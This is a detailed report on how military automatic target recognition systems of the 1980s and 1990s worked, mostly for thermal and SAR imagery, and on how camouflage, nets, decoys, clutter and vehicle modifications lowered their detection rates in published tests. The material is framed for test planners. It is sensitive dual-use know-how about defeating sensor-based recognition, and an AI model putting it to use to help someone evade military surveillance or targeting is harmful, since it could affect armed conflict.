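# Countermeasures against automatic target recognition before deep learning, and what they show about threats to military AI

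## What is automatic target recognition, and what counts as a countermeasure?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects, classifies or identifies military objects in sensor data, with or without a human checking the result. The objects are mostly vehicles, such as tanks, trucks, missile launchers, ships and aircraft. Research on ATR began around 1960, and by the mid-1980s engineers were putting it into cruise missiles, drones and aids for pilots who fly low at night. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a sensor or recogniser miss a target, misidentify it or report one that is not there. Many countermeasures are older than the software, since nets, paint and dummy vehicles also work against human observers.

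Systems differ in how much the software decides without a human. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the missile seeker as the fully autonomous case. A sensor and processor on the missile find the target in the last phase of flight, and no human checks the choice. In aided recognition, the software only marks places on an image and an operator decides. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a system of this kind, in which algorithms sifted millions of pixels per image and analysts reviewed the candidates. A reviewer who sees only the candidates can reject false ones but cannot restore a vehicle that the software missed.

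An object's signature is how it appears to a given sensor, such as its heat pattern or radar echo. Thermal cameras, which the older literature calls forward-looking infrared or FLIR, record the heat objects give off, so a tank shows up by its contrast with the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image, and works in darkness and through cloud. Much of the published work on SAR recognition uses the public MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset, which came from a 1990s US programme of the same name on recognising vehicles in SAR images.

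### One tank, from image to aimpoint

Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, is the standard account of the processing chain and assumes that the input is thermal images. Suppose a tank stands beside a forest road with its engine warm, and an aircraft with a thermal camera approaches.

Preprocessing cleans up the image. For example, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes speckle while keeping edges sharp. Other operations increase the contrast between a tank and the trees around it.

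Detection then picks out the small areas where a target might be. One common method slides two nested windows across the image and compares the inner window with the strip around it. A warm tank on cool ground produces a large difference. The right window size depends on the distance to the tank, which a passive thermal camera does not measure. Later stages process only the chosen areas, so they cannot recover a target that detection missed.

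Segmentation separates the tank from its background. The simplest methods assume that the whole target is brighter, or darker, than its surroundings. This assumption often fails in infrared images because part of a tank is hotter than the ground and part is colder. The software may then pick out only part of the tank.

The software computes features from the cut-out shape, which are numbers describing its outline, size and brightness. It then classifies the tank by assigning it to the class whose stored examples have the most similar features. A bad cut-out therefore produces bad features. According to Bhanu, nobody had thoroughly investigated how reliable the features remained under different segmentations.

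If several vehicles get this far, the software ranks them, follows them from frame to frame and selects an aim point on the chosen one. One tracker in the survey "coasts" when the target disappears behind something, using what it recorded beforehand to find the target again, but this works only if the target keeps the same velocity while out of view.

Radar systems followed much the same order. The system in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) used prescreening, discrimination and classification. Discrimination removes trees and other natural objects that reflect enough energy to pass the prescreener. This order saves computation because, as Dudgeon and Lacoss explain in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993), simple algorithms have to process every pixel, while more demanding ones run only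 on the few areas that remain. The drawback is that if the simplest algorithm misses a target, the better ones never process it.

### Missed targets, false alarms and misidentifications

A missed target is a real target that the system does not report. A false alarm is a report where there is no target. A misidentification is a real target reported under the wrong name. Engineers put the results in a confusion table, with the truth in the rows and the system's reports in the columns. The table below shows invented results for a test on 50 images.

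| What was there | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 trucks | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| Rocks, bushes, sheds | 20 | 10 | not counted |

The 40 vehicles in the right-hand column are missed targets. The 10 tanks reported as trucks and the 15 trucks reported as tanks are misidentifications, and the 30 reports in the bottom row are false alarms.

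Bhanu defines the probability of detection as detected targets divided by all targets, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Correct classification has the same denominator, so it is 135 of 200, or 67.5%. A developer who counts only the detected vehicles would report 135 of 160, or 84%, for the same system. There was no standard definition in 1986, so a percentage from the period is hard to interpret without its denominator. False alarm rates also depend on the denominator. Bhanu counts false alarms per image (0.6 here), whereas Ratches reports that testers usually count them per square degree of view in ground combat and per square kilometre from the air.

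Writers also disagree on the names for levels of recognition. Ratches uses "classification" for telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, "recognition" for telling a tank from a truck, and "identification" for telling an American M1 tank from a Soviet T-72. Bhanu uses "classification" for telling a tank from a truck. From here on, "misidentification" means a wrong name at any of these levels.

Missed targets and false alarms trade off against each other. The software gives each candidate a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more real targets but also causes more false alarms from objects such as bushes. Plotting detections against false alarms for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Machine Intelligent Automatic Recognition of Critical Mobile Targets in Laser Radar Imagery*, Delanoy et al. (1993) wanted a high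 probability of detecting mobile missile launchers but could tolerate few false alarms, because an aircraft carries few weapons, has limited time over the area and relies on operators who can pursue only a limited number of reports. Ratches adds that an operator who gets too many false alarms may switch the system off, and that firing at a false target gives away the shooter's position.

So an opponent can benefit from false alarms even when nobody fires at them. If dummy vehicles lead the operator to raise the threshold, some real vehicles will fall below it and be missed.

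### The families of countermeasure

Five of the six families below come from the U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999), a field manual for company-level leaders that the Army replaced in 2010 with a publication of the same title. The sixth, jamming, is not among the 1999 manual's techniques. The manual does not mention recognition algorithms, so the last two columns are inferences from how the chain works.

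| Family | What the opponent does | Error sought | Stage it mainly strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Puts a barrier between sensor and target | Missed target | Detection |
| Blending | Reduces the target's contrast with its background | Missed target | Detection, then segmentation |
| Disguising | Makes the target resemble something of greater or lesser importance | Misidentification | Features and classification |
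| Disrupting | Breaks up regular shapes and patterns | Missed target or misidentification | Segmentation and features |
| Decoying | Presents a false target | False alarm | Detection through classification, all of which must accept it |
| Jamming | Sends energy into the sensor to mask real signals or create false ones | Missed target or false alarm | Sensor data, before preprocessing; also tracking |

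Hiding and blending are the two main forms of concealment. Blending, disguising and disrupting are forms of signature management, which means changing an object's signature to make it harder to detect or identify. A decoy is an object or signal meant to be mistaken for a target.

Each family describes a purpose, and one material can serve several. The Army's table lists smoke under hiding, disrupting and decoying. It lists signal generators as radar decoys, which makes them very similar to jamming that creates false echoes. In a test report, the type of error that followed therefore matters more than what the opponent used.

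The effect of a countermeasure also depends on the sensor, so the claim that "camouflage defeats ATR" is too vague to test unless it specifies which sensor was used. Light foliage can completely hide a vehicle from the eye and still be transparent to imaging radar, and the U.S. Army warns that very few materials protect across the whole spectrum. Bhanu mentions resistance to countermeasures as one advantage of combining sensors.

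Countermeasures can also backfire. According to the U.S. Army, an enemy who takes a decoy for the real thing has less reason to keep searching, but one who spots a poor decoy will search harder, because decoys usually stand near what they protect. The Army's manual gives a decoy tank in the middle of a lake as an example of bad placement. A person would realise the tank was fake, but a recogniser of the 1980s might well have reported it as a target, since these systems made very little use of context, according to Bhanu.

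### Where ordinary variation ends

A tank's signature changes even when no enemy is trying to change it. Dudgeon and Lacoss point out that a tank can be hotter or colder than its background, has a different shape from the side than from the front, and can turn its turret and raise its gun. Clutter, meaning everything in a scene that is not a target but produces a signal the recogniser must reject, can also change from an empty meadow in one image to a town in the next.

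Testers call the harder part of this range extended operating conditions, meaning test conditions that differ from the training conditions, such as a new viewing angle, a turned turret or partial cover. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes how each category of these conditions, including differences between individual vehicles of the same type, affects a SAR signature.

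Natural variation and a countermeasure can be identical in sensor data. Mud on a hull has the same effect whether it splashed there or a soldier smeared it on, and a tank among trees produces the same image whether the crew wanted shade or cover. Ratches therefore treats camouflage and decoys as things that widen the range of signatures a recogniser must handle. Clutter becomes a countermeasure when an opponent chooses it to avoid recognition. A test on a fair sample of natural conditions gives average performance across them, but an opponent who knows that recognition fails at tree lines will park there, so the average no longer predicts how well the recogniser will perform against that opponent.

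This also limits what the early success rates can show. Bhanu wrote that developers had reported good classification from algorithms that had "no provision for countermeasures" and were tested on very limited data. In practice, he wrote, the algorithms were only partly successful and had high false alarm rates. He attributed this to signatures that did not repeat, clutter shaped like targets, partly hidden targets, small databases and neglect of context, all of which can occur without an enemy.

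All the measures described so far are conventional countermeasures, meaning concealment, decoys, clutter or jamming designed without computing against a particular recognition model. A computed attack is a change to the input found by optimising against a recognition model or a substitute for it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Computed attacks appear in the attack catalogs, which are public lists of ways to attack machine-learning systems. The main ones are ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, and AI 100-2, from the US standards agency NIST.

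### Can they, would they, and what would it do?

Threat evidence is the grounds for believing that an opponent can use a countermeasure, that they would use it, and that it would have a stated effect. Each of these claims needs its own support, though people often treat them as one.

Evidence that an opponent *can* use a countermeasure comes from equipment, training and cost. An army's capability can vary by countermeasure. In 1999 the U.S. Army could supply camouflage nets through ordinary channels, but radar-absorbing material was expensive and not yet widely available. Ordinary troops can use simple measures. Army Battle Lab's *Survivability* (2026), a poster for Australian soldiers, tells them to use thermal camouflage, spread out and build dummy vehicles.

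Whether an opponent *would* use a countermeasure depends on doctrine, past conduct and how much of a burden the measure places on its user. The U.S. Army tells its commanders that concealment must not be so elaborate that it hinders the mission, and other armies face the same trade-off. The Army's manual cites Iraq, which used *maskirovka*, the Soviet doctrine of concealment and deception, to keep its Scud missiles in action under persistent coalition attack in the 1991 Gulf War. This is decent evidence of willingness, but the manual gives no figures for it and the example does not involve recognition software.

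A *stated effect* has to be measured. The U.S. Army concedes in its manual that until recently nobody had scientifically quantified what camouflage and decoys achieve, so many in the US military doubted their value. In a joint test completed in 1995, US attack aircraft flew against targets before and after troops applied the techniques, in desert, temperate and subarctic settings. Correct attacks fell greatly, most of all where decoys were part of the plan, and each of the five techniques helped to some degree. This controlled comparison is much better evidence than the Gulf War anecdote, but the manual's summary gives no numbers. The test also measured only manned attacks, and the result may not carry over fully to an algorithm, which may make mistakes a pilot would not, and vice versa.

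Test planners need all of this because they cannot test everything. Bhanu estimated that training a classifier takes 10 to 200 samples for each combination of viewing angle, vehicle class and scenario. With ten vehicle types, eight angles and five scenarios, that comes to 4,000 to 80,000 images, and imaging each combination with and without a net doubles the total. Ratches says evaluators must settle for a judicious sample, and that government evaluators and industrial developers usually quarrel over the choice. Kolodzy (1993), in *Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation*, called the testing and acceptance of military ATR "elusive".

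Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one countermeasure cuts detection from 80% to 20%, but an opponent would use it in only one engagement in fifty. Averaged over all engagements, it lowers detection by 1.2 percentage points. A net that cuts detection from 80% to 70%, and that the opponent puts on every vehicle, lowers it by 10. A planner who knew only the effect sizes would test the rare measure first. Knowing only what the opponent owns and habitually does could instead lead the planner to spend the budget on nets that don't affect the sensor in question.

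The one-in-fifty figure is the part of that calculation most likely to change, because an opponent who finds out that the rare measure works will use it more often. Having little evidence that an opponent intends to use a countermeasure is therefore a weak reason to skip it if it is cheap and has a large measured effect.

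## How did recognisers work before deep learning, and what did each depend on?

A test planner can often guess which countermeasures are worth testing from what the recogniser measures. Before deep learning, engineers relied mainly on four designs: contrast detectors, classifiers on hand-chosen features, template matching and model-based recognition. Working systems usually ran several of them in sequence. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published detailed accounts of their SAR systems, which used the first three designs.

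### Contrast detectors

A contrast detector picks out whatever differs from its immediate surroundings. The detector that Novak and colleagues described in 1993 works through a SAR image cell by cell. It takes the brightness of one cell, x, and compares it with a ring of 80 cells around it, whose average brightness is μ and whose standard deviation is σ. It reports a possible target if

(x − μ) / σ > K

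where K is a threshold that the designer chooses. A gap between the cell and the ring, the guard area, stops the tank's own bright cells from counting as background. Engineers call this the two-parameter test, after μ and σ.

Dividing by σ adjusts the test to the terrain. An object slightly brighter than a smooth meadow is unusual, while the same object at the edge of a wood may be no brighter than many of the trees.

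Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground around a tank averages −15 dB with a standard deviation of 3 dB, that the tank returns 3 dB, and that K is 4. (Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power.)

| Situation | x | μ | σ | Score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 3 dB | −15 dB | 3 dB | 6.0 | Yes |
| Signature reduced by 8 dB | −5 dB | −15 dB | 3 dB | 3.3 | No |
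| Surroundings twice as varied | 3 dB | −15 dB | 6 dB | 3.0 | No |
| Both changes | −5 dB | −15 dB | 6 dB | 1.7 | No |

After the 8 dB reduction, the tank still reflects ten times as much power as the average ground around it, but that is no longer enough for detection. In the third row, the crew has parked the untreated tank on rougher ground, which here lowers the score slightly more than treating the vehicle does. A second vehicle or a metal shed inside the ring can have a similar effect, because it raises both μ and σ.

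The designer could lower K to 3 and recover the tank in the second row. But if the clutter followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 1,350 cells in every million would exceed a threshold of 3 by chance, compared with about 32 for a threshold of 4. At one-metre resolution, a million cells cover one square kilometre. Novak and colleagues note that high-resolution SAR clutter is typically not Gaussian, so a fixed K does not always give a fixed rate of false alarms, though they still found the test effective. With K set to 3.5, the system they described in 1997 detected 95% of the targets and also reported 905 false objects in 30 square kilometres of clutter.

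Thermal detectors borrowed the idea of looking for contrast from radar. They have to look for targets both hotter and colder than the background, and a tank at the same temperature as its background gives them no contrast to detect. Bhanu describes alternatives that use edges instead of brightness. One is the spoke filter, a mask with eight arms that examines the strength and direction of edges around a point, and it needs enough of the target's outline to be visible. Bhanu also reports that edge-based methods of separating a target from its background have problems when brightness varies a lot across the target. In a thermal image, uneven heat causes this variation.

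An active sensor such as a laser could measure the distance that a thermal detector needs for setting its window size. Bhanu warns that using one risks revealing the aircraft and creates another opportunity for countermeasures.

### Classifiers on hand-chosen features

Most of the bright objects that a detector passes on are not vehicles. The next design measures a few features of each object, such as length and brightness, and checks whether they are typical of a target. According to Bhanu, this relies on the hypothesis that objects of the same class have similar features and objects of different classes have clearly different ones. On a scatter plot of length against brightness, for example, tanks would form one cloud of points and trees another.

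In the 1993 Lincoln system, the software first slides and rotates a tank-sized rectangle over the object until the rectangle contains as much radar energy as possible. This gives the object's position and orientation. The software then calculates three features:

- The standard deviation measures how much brightness varies within the rectangle. It is usually much higher for vehicles than for natural clutter.
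- The fill ratio is the share of the total power that comes from the brightest 5% of pixels. Vehicles have a few very strong reflectors, while trees spread their power more evenly.
- The fractal dimension measures how the brightest pixels are arranged.

To estimate the fractal dimension, the software keeps the 50 brightest pixels and counts how many boxes of two by two pixels it needs to cover them. The estimate is log₂(M₁/M₂), where M₁ is the number of pixels and M₂ the number of boxes. It ranges from 0, when every pixel is isolated and needs its own box, to 2, when the pixels form a solid block and each box covers four. For one tree, the 50 pixels needed 41 boxes, which gives 0.29. Man-made objects have higher values because their bright pixels tend to form lines and blocks.

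Finally, the software combines the features into a single measure of distance from the training examples of targets, and rejects an object if that distance is too large. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka, 1993) compared fifteen features from four organisations to find the best set. Bhanu reports that many other designers chose features informally by looking at histograms, and generally assumed Gaussian distributions even where the data might not follow them.

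Performance depended heavily on the choice of features. In the 1997 system, a distance calculated from four features rejected only 263 of the 905 false objects at a setting that gave 95% detection. Novak and colleagues then added a second score, based on brightness in concentric bands around the object's centre. Together the two scores rejected 875 of the 905, but detection fell to 90%.

Designers used the same approach to name vehicles. The most common features in Bhanu's survey are Hu's moments, numbers calculated from how a shape's pixels are distributed. They stay the same when the shape moves, grows or rotates within the image. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares these numbers with those of stored examples. Linear and quadratic classifiers draw straight or curved boundaries between the classes, and a tree classifier separates them in a series of two-way splits.

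Each moment is a sum over the whole shape, so if a bush covers the back of a tank, every moment may change even though most of the tank is still visible. *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) describes such global features as very susceptible to partial cover and to articulation, the movement of parts such as a turret. A better classifier helps little, because the measurements it receives already describe a different shape.

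Some later classifiers modelled the radar signal itself. Echoes from different parts of a vehicle reinforce or cancel each other, so a change of a few centimetres in the parts' relative distances from the radar can alter the image. *SAR ATR performance using a conditionally Gaussian model* (O'Sullivan, DeVore and colleagues, 2001) treats these fluctuations as random, with a distribution that depends on the vehicle's type and orientation. Its algorithms estimate both together. This accounts for the fluctuations, but a vehicle with a missing or extra part may no longer fit the distribution for its type.

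### Template matching

Template matching compares whole images rather than features. The 1997 Lincoln system held 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. Each template was an average view of the vehicle over a small range of angles.

To compare an image with pixels x₁ to x_N against a template with pixels t₁ to t_N, the software calculates the mean squared error:

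E = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

A perfect match has an error of 0. The software shifts the image by a few pixels in each direction to line it up with the template, and keeps the smallest error for each vehicle type. It then reports the type with the smallest error, or "unknown" if even that match is too poor.

Why this fails on an unlisted configuration is clear even with four pixels. The numbers are again invented.

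| Image | Pixel values | Error against tank template | Error against truck template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank template | 8, 2, 6, 1 | | |
| Truck template | 5, 5, 3, 4 | | |
| Tank, turret forward | 7, 2, 6, 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Same tank, turret turned | 7, 2, 2, 6 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

When the turret turns, one bright return moves from the third pixel to the fourth. The tank template now differs greatly from the image at both pixels, and squaring makes those two differences outweigh the two pixels that still match. The truck template has middling values everywhere, so it differs moderately at every pixel and is the closer match overall. With a rejection threshold of 4, the software would report "unknown" instead of "truck".

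In the 1997 test, one T-72 tank had fuel drums on its rear, unlike the T-72 in the library, and the software reported 39 of its 255 images as unknown. For a T-72 without side skirts, it reported only 4 of 251 as unknown, so a change that is obvious to the eye can evidently matter little to radar.

The software can also mistake a vehicle missing from its library for one that is in it. Novak and colleagues tested it on the HMMWV, an American utility vehicle that it should have rejected. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, it correctly rejected 187 of 244 HMMWV images but mistook 37 for M113 personnel carriers. At 1 metre, it mistook 145 for M113s. Correct classification over the whole test, including correct HMMWV rejections, fell from 93.9% at 0.3 metres to 45.4% at 1 metre. The method therefore also needs images sharp enough to show the differences between vehicles.

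Covering more configurations of a vehicle requires many more templates. Adding the turret's position in 5-degree steps would increase the number per vehicle from 72 to 5,184, and allowing for fuel drums on or off and skirts on or off would raise it to 20,736. Jones and Bhanu call this a "combinatorial explosion". Someone also has to obtain an image of each configuration, and the possible forms of partial cover cannot all be listed, because a bush can hide any part of a vehicle.

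Computation was already a problem with 72 angles. Matching one candidate against ten types at 72 angles and 625 shifts takes 450,000 comparisons. Novak and colleagues reduced this to 7,290 by running a coarse match first and keeping only the five most promising types and the likeliest angles. The correct type was missing from those five about 5% of the time, and the finer match could not recover it. The system ran about thirty times faster, but correct classification in the test fell from 73.4% to 70.0%.

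Averaging was another way to cover more variation. Worrell, Parker and Bryant (1997), in *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness*, found large differences between vehicles of the same type for some targets and reported benefits from "mixture templates". A broader template may also match more vehicles of other types.

Even a vehicle in a listed configuration could cause errors. Verbout, Irving and Hanes, in *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (1993), found surprisingly poor results for some vehicle types, because the radar geometry of the new image differed from that of the best-matching template. SAR images are sensitive to angle. In Jones and Bhanu's data, very few of a vehicle's bright points stayed visible throughout a rotation of even 5 degrees, the width of one Lincoln template. Verbout and colleagues corrected the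 problem by using three-dimensional information about the target to generate the reference image, a step towards predicting images instead of storing them.

### Small neural networks

Neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s could learn the differences between vehicles from examples. Dudgeon and Lacoss distinguish two kinds. A supervised network adjusts its parameters to classify labelled examples as well as possible. An unsupervised network groups similar images and starts a new group when an image resembles none of the existing ones. A developer then usually names each group after its most common vehicle. In the spring 1993 issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Waxman, Seibert and colleagues describe an unsupervised system that took ideas from macaque vision. They built it to recognise aircraft in ordinary images and later adapted it to ground targets in SAR. Some of these networks still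 had the main weakness of a stored library. Jones and Bhanu point out that they in effect learned templates, so a turned turret creates the same problem for them. Dudgeon and Lacoss considered it a challenge to get good performance across the full range of targets and backgrounds from limited training data.

### Model-based recognition and MSTAR

The MSTAR programme tried to avoid the enormous library by calculating a vehicle's expected appearance when the system needed it. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the programme with the Air Force's research laboratory. Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999), in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit*, write that the system had to handle changing viewing geometry, any orientation or configuration, different deployments, and strong variation between vehicles of the same type. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998),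 in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, include partly hidden vehicles among the programme's goals.

They describe a cycle of prediction, extraction, matching and search. Suppose the radar has imaged a T-72 with its turret turned to the right.

1. The system starts with a few hypotheses about what is in the image. One of them is "T-72, hull at 40 degrees, turret forward".
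2. The prediction module takes a three-dimensional computer model of the T-72 and calculates the radar features it would produce in that position.
3. The extraction module finds the features that are actually in the image.
4. The matching module compares the two sets. Here the features from the hull agree and those from the turret do not.
5. The search module chooses what to try next, such as the same tank with its turret at a different angle, and the cycle repeats until a hypothesis fits well enough or the system gives up.

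The system can therefore recognise a turret position that nobody has imaged. It doesn't need retraining, because changing the hypothesis changes the prediction.

Dudgeon and Lacoss explain that a model-based system typically uses local features, such as corners and bright points, that belong to identifiable parts of the vehicle. If a bush covers the rear of a tank, the system can still match the features at the front. This is its main advantage, at least in principle, over systems that use moments or whole-image templates.

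The design still depended on the computer model being right. In some systems, analysts built the models by hand, which took a long time. A model of a clean T-72 does not include brushwood on the hull or a net over the turret, so the system cannot predict their effects unless someone adds them to the model.

It also assumed that the radar predictions were accurate. Keydel, Williams and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR* that MSTAR's prediction module had to account for uncertainty in its own predictions. Jones and Bhanu's measurements suggest how far predictions could differ from real radar returns. They measured how many of a tank's strongest reflections stay in exactly the same place when the turret turns. For a T-72 simulated with XPATCH, a program that predicts radar signatures from computer models, the figure was about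 half. For a real T-72 it was 17%, or 58% if a reflection could move by one pixel. The two tests used different turret and radar angles, so part of the difference may come from the setup. Still, a matching module that required exact positions would do much worse on real tanks than in simulation, and one that tolerates small shifts has less information for telling similar vehicles apart.

Model-based systems also depended on the correct answer being among the hypotheses they tested. They could not try every vehicle in every position, and the search module described in *Search algorithms for model-based SAR ATR* (Wissinger, Washburn and colleagues, 1996) was meant to minimise computation. If the first hypotheses are poor, the search may never reach the right one, which Dudgeon and Lacoss listed as an open research problem in 1993. Cover makes this problem harder by removing evidence that the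 search needs, and Jones and Bhanu observe that most model-based systems were optimised for vehicles in full view.

It is hard to tell from the open literature of the time how far MSTAR solved the problem of moving parts. When Jones and Bhanu submitted their paper in 1999, they knew of no published work by anyone else on recognising articulated vehicles in SAR images. Their system matched the reflections that stay in place when the turret turns, so it needed only a model with the turret forward. This was simpler than calculating each turret position.

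The programme's most lasting product was its data, and results reported "on MSTAR" are usually results on the public dataset, not from the model-based system. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the standard test, which uses ten vehicle types, with training images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test images at 15 degrees. This two-degree difference is much easier to handle than the conditions the programme set out to address. The backgrounds are also so alike that a recogniser can score well even when the target is absent. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser can handle turned turrets or partial cover.

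Each of these designs fails when its particular cue disappears, and several of the changes that remove a cue require no special equipment.

| Design | Cue it relied on | Change that removes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | Difference from the nearby background, relative to how much that background varies | A weaker signature, or more varied surroundings |
| Classifier on hand-chosen features | Measurements of the whole object that resemble those of training examples | Partial cover, a moved part, or a poor cut-out |
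| Template matching | Pixel-by-pixel similarity to a stored image | A configuration, variant or viewing angle missing from the library |
| Small neural network | Patterns learned from a limited set of examples | An appearance unlike the training examples |
| Model-based recognition | Local features where the computer model predicts them | Cover over too many parts, or additions and alterations missing from the model |

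## How much did concealment, clutter and changed appearance lower recognition?

In a 1993 test at Lincoln Laboratory, a SAR recogniser detected every uncamouflaged vehicle but only 70% of the camouflaged ones. Recognition losses from clutter and changed appearance varied much more between tests, and often depended as much on image quality as on what the image showed.

### Camouflage and thermal contrast

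In the 1993 test, Novak and colleagues used 339 targets, 162 under radar camouflage and 177 without it. The targets were tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers, and the camouflaged ones stood in realistic positions. An airborne radar imaged the targets from 7 km away at a resolution of about 0.3 metres. The recogniser had three stages, the last of which was a template classifier.

The test also compared two kinds of radar image. A radar can send and receive waves that oscillate horizontally or vertically. The "full polarisation" images combined three such channels to reduce speckle, or graininess. The "single polarisation" images used only the horizontal channel.

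| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Bare vehicles detected, full polarisation | Camouflaged vehicles detected, full polarisation | Camouflaged vehicles detected, single polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 30 | 100% | 82% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| Classification | 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 24% |

With full polarisation, 18 of the 30 percentage points were lost at the first stage, the contrast detector. A camouflaged vehicle that passed this stage had an 85% chance of passing the other two. So the camouflage worked mainly by reducing contrast, and much less by making vehicles look like something else.

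The single-polarisation result is much worse, but it is hard to say how much camouflage contributed. Novak and colleagues give no single-polarisation figures for bare vehicles, which might also have been hard to recognise in the grainier images.

"Detected" in the last row means the classifier accepted the object as one of the three vehicle types, even if it chose the wrong one. With full polarisation, the classifier named 85% of the accepted camouflaged vehicles correctly, or about 60% of all camouflaged vehicles (0.70 × 0.85). The next table covers only the objects that reached the classifier.

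| What was there | Reported as tank | Reported as personnel carrier | Reported as howitzer | Rejected as clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged tank | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Camouflaged personnel carrier | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Camouflaged howitzer | 0% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Clutter | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

The classifier labeled every misidentified vehicle as a personnel carrier, along with all the clutter it accepted. The personnel-carrier templates were probably the least selective of the three sets. If so, the 96% for personnel carriers is partly due to the classifier assigning that label too readily.

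The main weakness of the test is its baseline. Novak and colleagues trained the system on the same bare vehicles and set the thresholds so that all of them would pass, which made the 100% a design choice. A bare tank that the system had never seen might have failed too, so the 30-point gap combines the effects of camouflage, realistic deployment and unfamiliarity.

In a 1997 Lincoln test, Novak and colleagues ran a template classifier on uncamouflaged vehicles of the same types it was trained on, but not the same individual vehicles. It identified about 96% of the images correctly at 0.3-metre resolution. This suggests that camouflage and deployment, rather than unfamiliar vehicles, caused most of the 1993 loss. The comparison is loose, because the 1997 test used a different radar and classifier and skipped the detection stage.

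Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance of a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, got a much better result against camouflage nets. They used 136 images of netted vehicles, half of them M48 tanks and half M55 howitzers, and 56 square kilometres of clutter. This time they fixed the detection rate and counted the false alarms, setting the first two stages to pass every netted vehicle and the classifier to accept 90% of them.

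| Radar image | False alarms after prescreening | After discrimination | After classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m, full polarisation | 3,457 | 709 | 6 |
| 0.3 m, single polarisation | 8,739 | 3,758 | 229 |
| 1 m, full polarisation | 13,176 | 4,401 | 1,115 |
| 1 m, single polarisation | 25,873 | 18,562 | 12,610 |

With the best images, the system detected 90% of the netted vehicles, with about 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. The 1993 system had detected 70%, with 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. The newer system had a larger set of candidate features and a different classifier, and its test included no personnel carriers.

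The test also favoured the system, because Novak and colleagues chose its features using the same netted vehicles and clutter. They tried all 4,017 combinations of three or more of the twelve available features and kept the best one. They then checked the chosen features on 18 square kilometres of new clutter, where the system produced only three false alarms. But they did not check them on new netted vehicles, so the 90% is a best case.

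Poorer images changed how the classifier labelled the howitzers, even though the detection rate stayed the same. At 1 metre resolution with full polarisation, it still accepted 59 of the 68 netted howitzers as targets but reported 50 of them as tanks, an error that the detection rate alone would not show.

The 1995 test also shows that a prescreener sensitive enough to detect vehicles under nets produces more false alarms. Detecting all of these vehicles at 1 metre with full polarisation produced about 235 false alarms per square kilometre at the first stage. In 1993, prescreening at the same resolution had produced 30 per square kilometre while detecting 82% of targets. The targets differed, so the comparison is only approximate. When Novak and colleagues passed the 13,176 false alarms from the 1995 test to later stages that used 0.3-metre images, only six remained. A designer with sharp,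 fully polarised images can therefore use a very sensitive prescreener, though this requires more computation.

For thermal cameras, the best evidence on contrast comes from *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming Systems* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of ten years of work at US Army laboratories. The laboratories had evaluated more than 75 recognisers since the early 1980s. Many of the tests used a television camera to film a 1:400 scale model of terrain with hand-painted vehicles, rocks and trees, and inverted the picture to resemble a thermal image. According to the review, several experiments found no statistical difference between performance on these images and on matching real thermal images.

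One experiment measured how detection by eight recognisers changed with the signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the difference between the target and its local background divided by the sensor's noise. The recognisers used very different methods, but detection typically began to fall steeply when the ratio dropped to around five. Ratches and colleagues knew of no theory that explained this. Some recognisers kept detecting targets at lower ratios, but only because their developers had lowered the thresholds and accepted many false alarms.

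A steep drop like this makes an average figure for thermal concealment misleading. A net that halves the ratio might make little difference to warm vehicles that start at 20, but it could hide most of the cooler vehicles that start at six.

### Changed appearance and partial cover

The MSTAR programme's extended operating conditions covered many ways besides camouflage that a vehicle can stop resembling the training data. One is layover, in which a tall object such as a tree appears shifted towards the radar and overlaps the vehicle in the image. Keydel and colleagues write that the conditions can change a signature profoundly. Their examples are synthetic images that show how a signature changes, but they do not measure how many vehicles a recogniser would miss.

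In the 1997 Lincoln test, which used real vehicles, Novak and colleagues also tried the two altered T-72s at lower resolutions.

| Resolution | T-72 with fuel drums, named correctly | T-72 without skirts, named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 m | 85% | 96% |
| 1 m | 37% | 51% |

At every resolution, recognition was 11 to 14 points lower for the tank with fuel drums than for the one without. Coarsening the resolution from 0.5 to 1 metre lowered recognition of each tank by more than 40 points. So if the images are blurred, the recogniser may fail on a T-72 whether or not the crew has changed anything.

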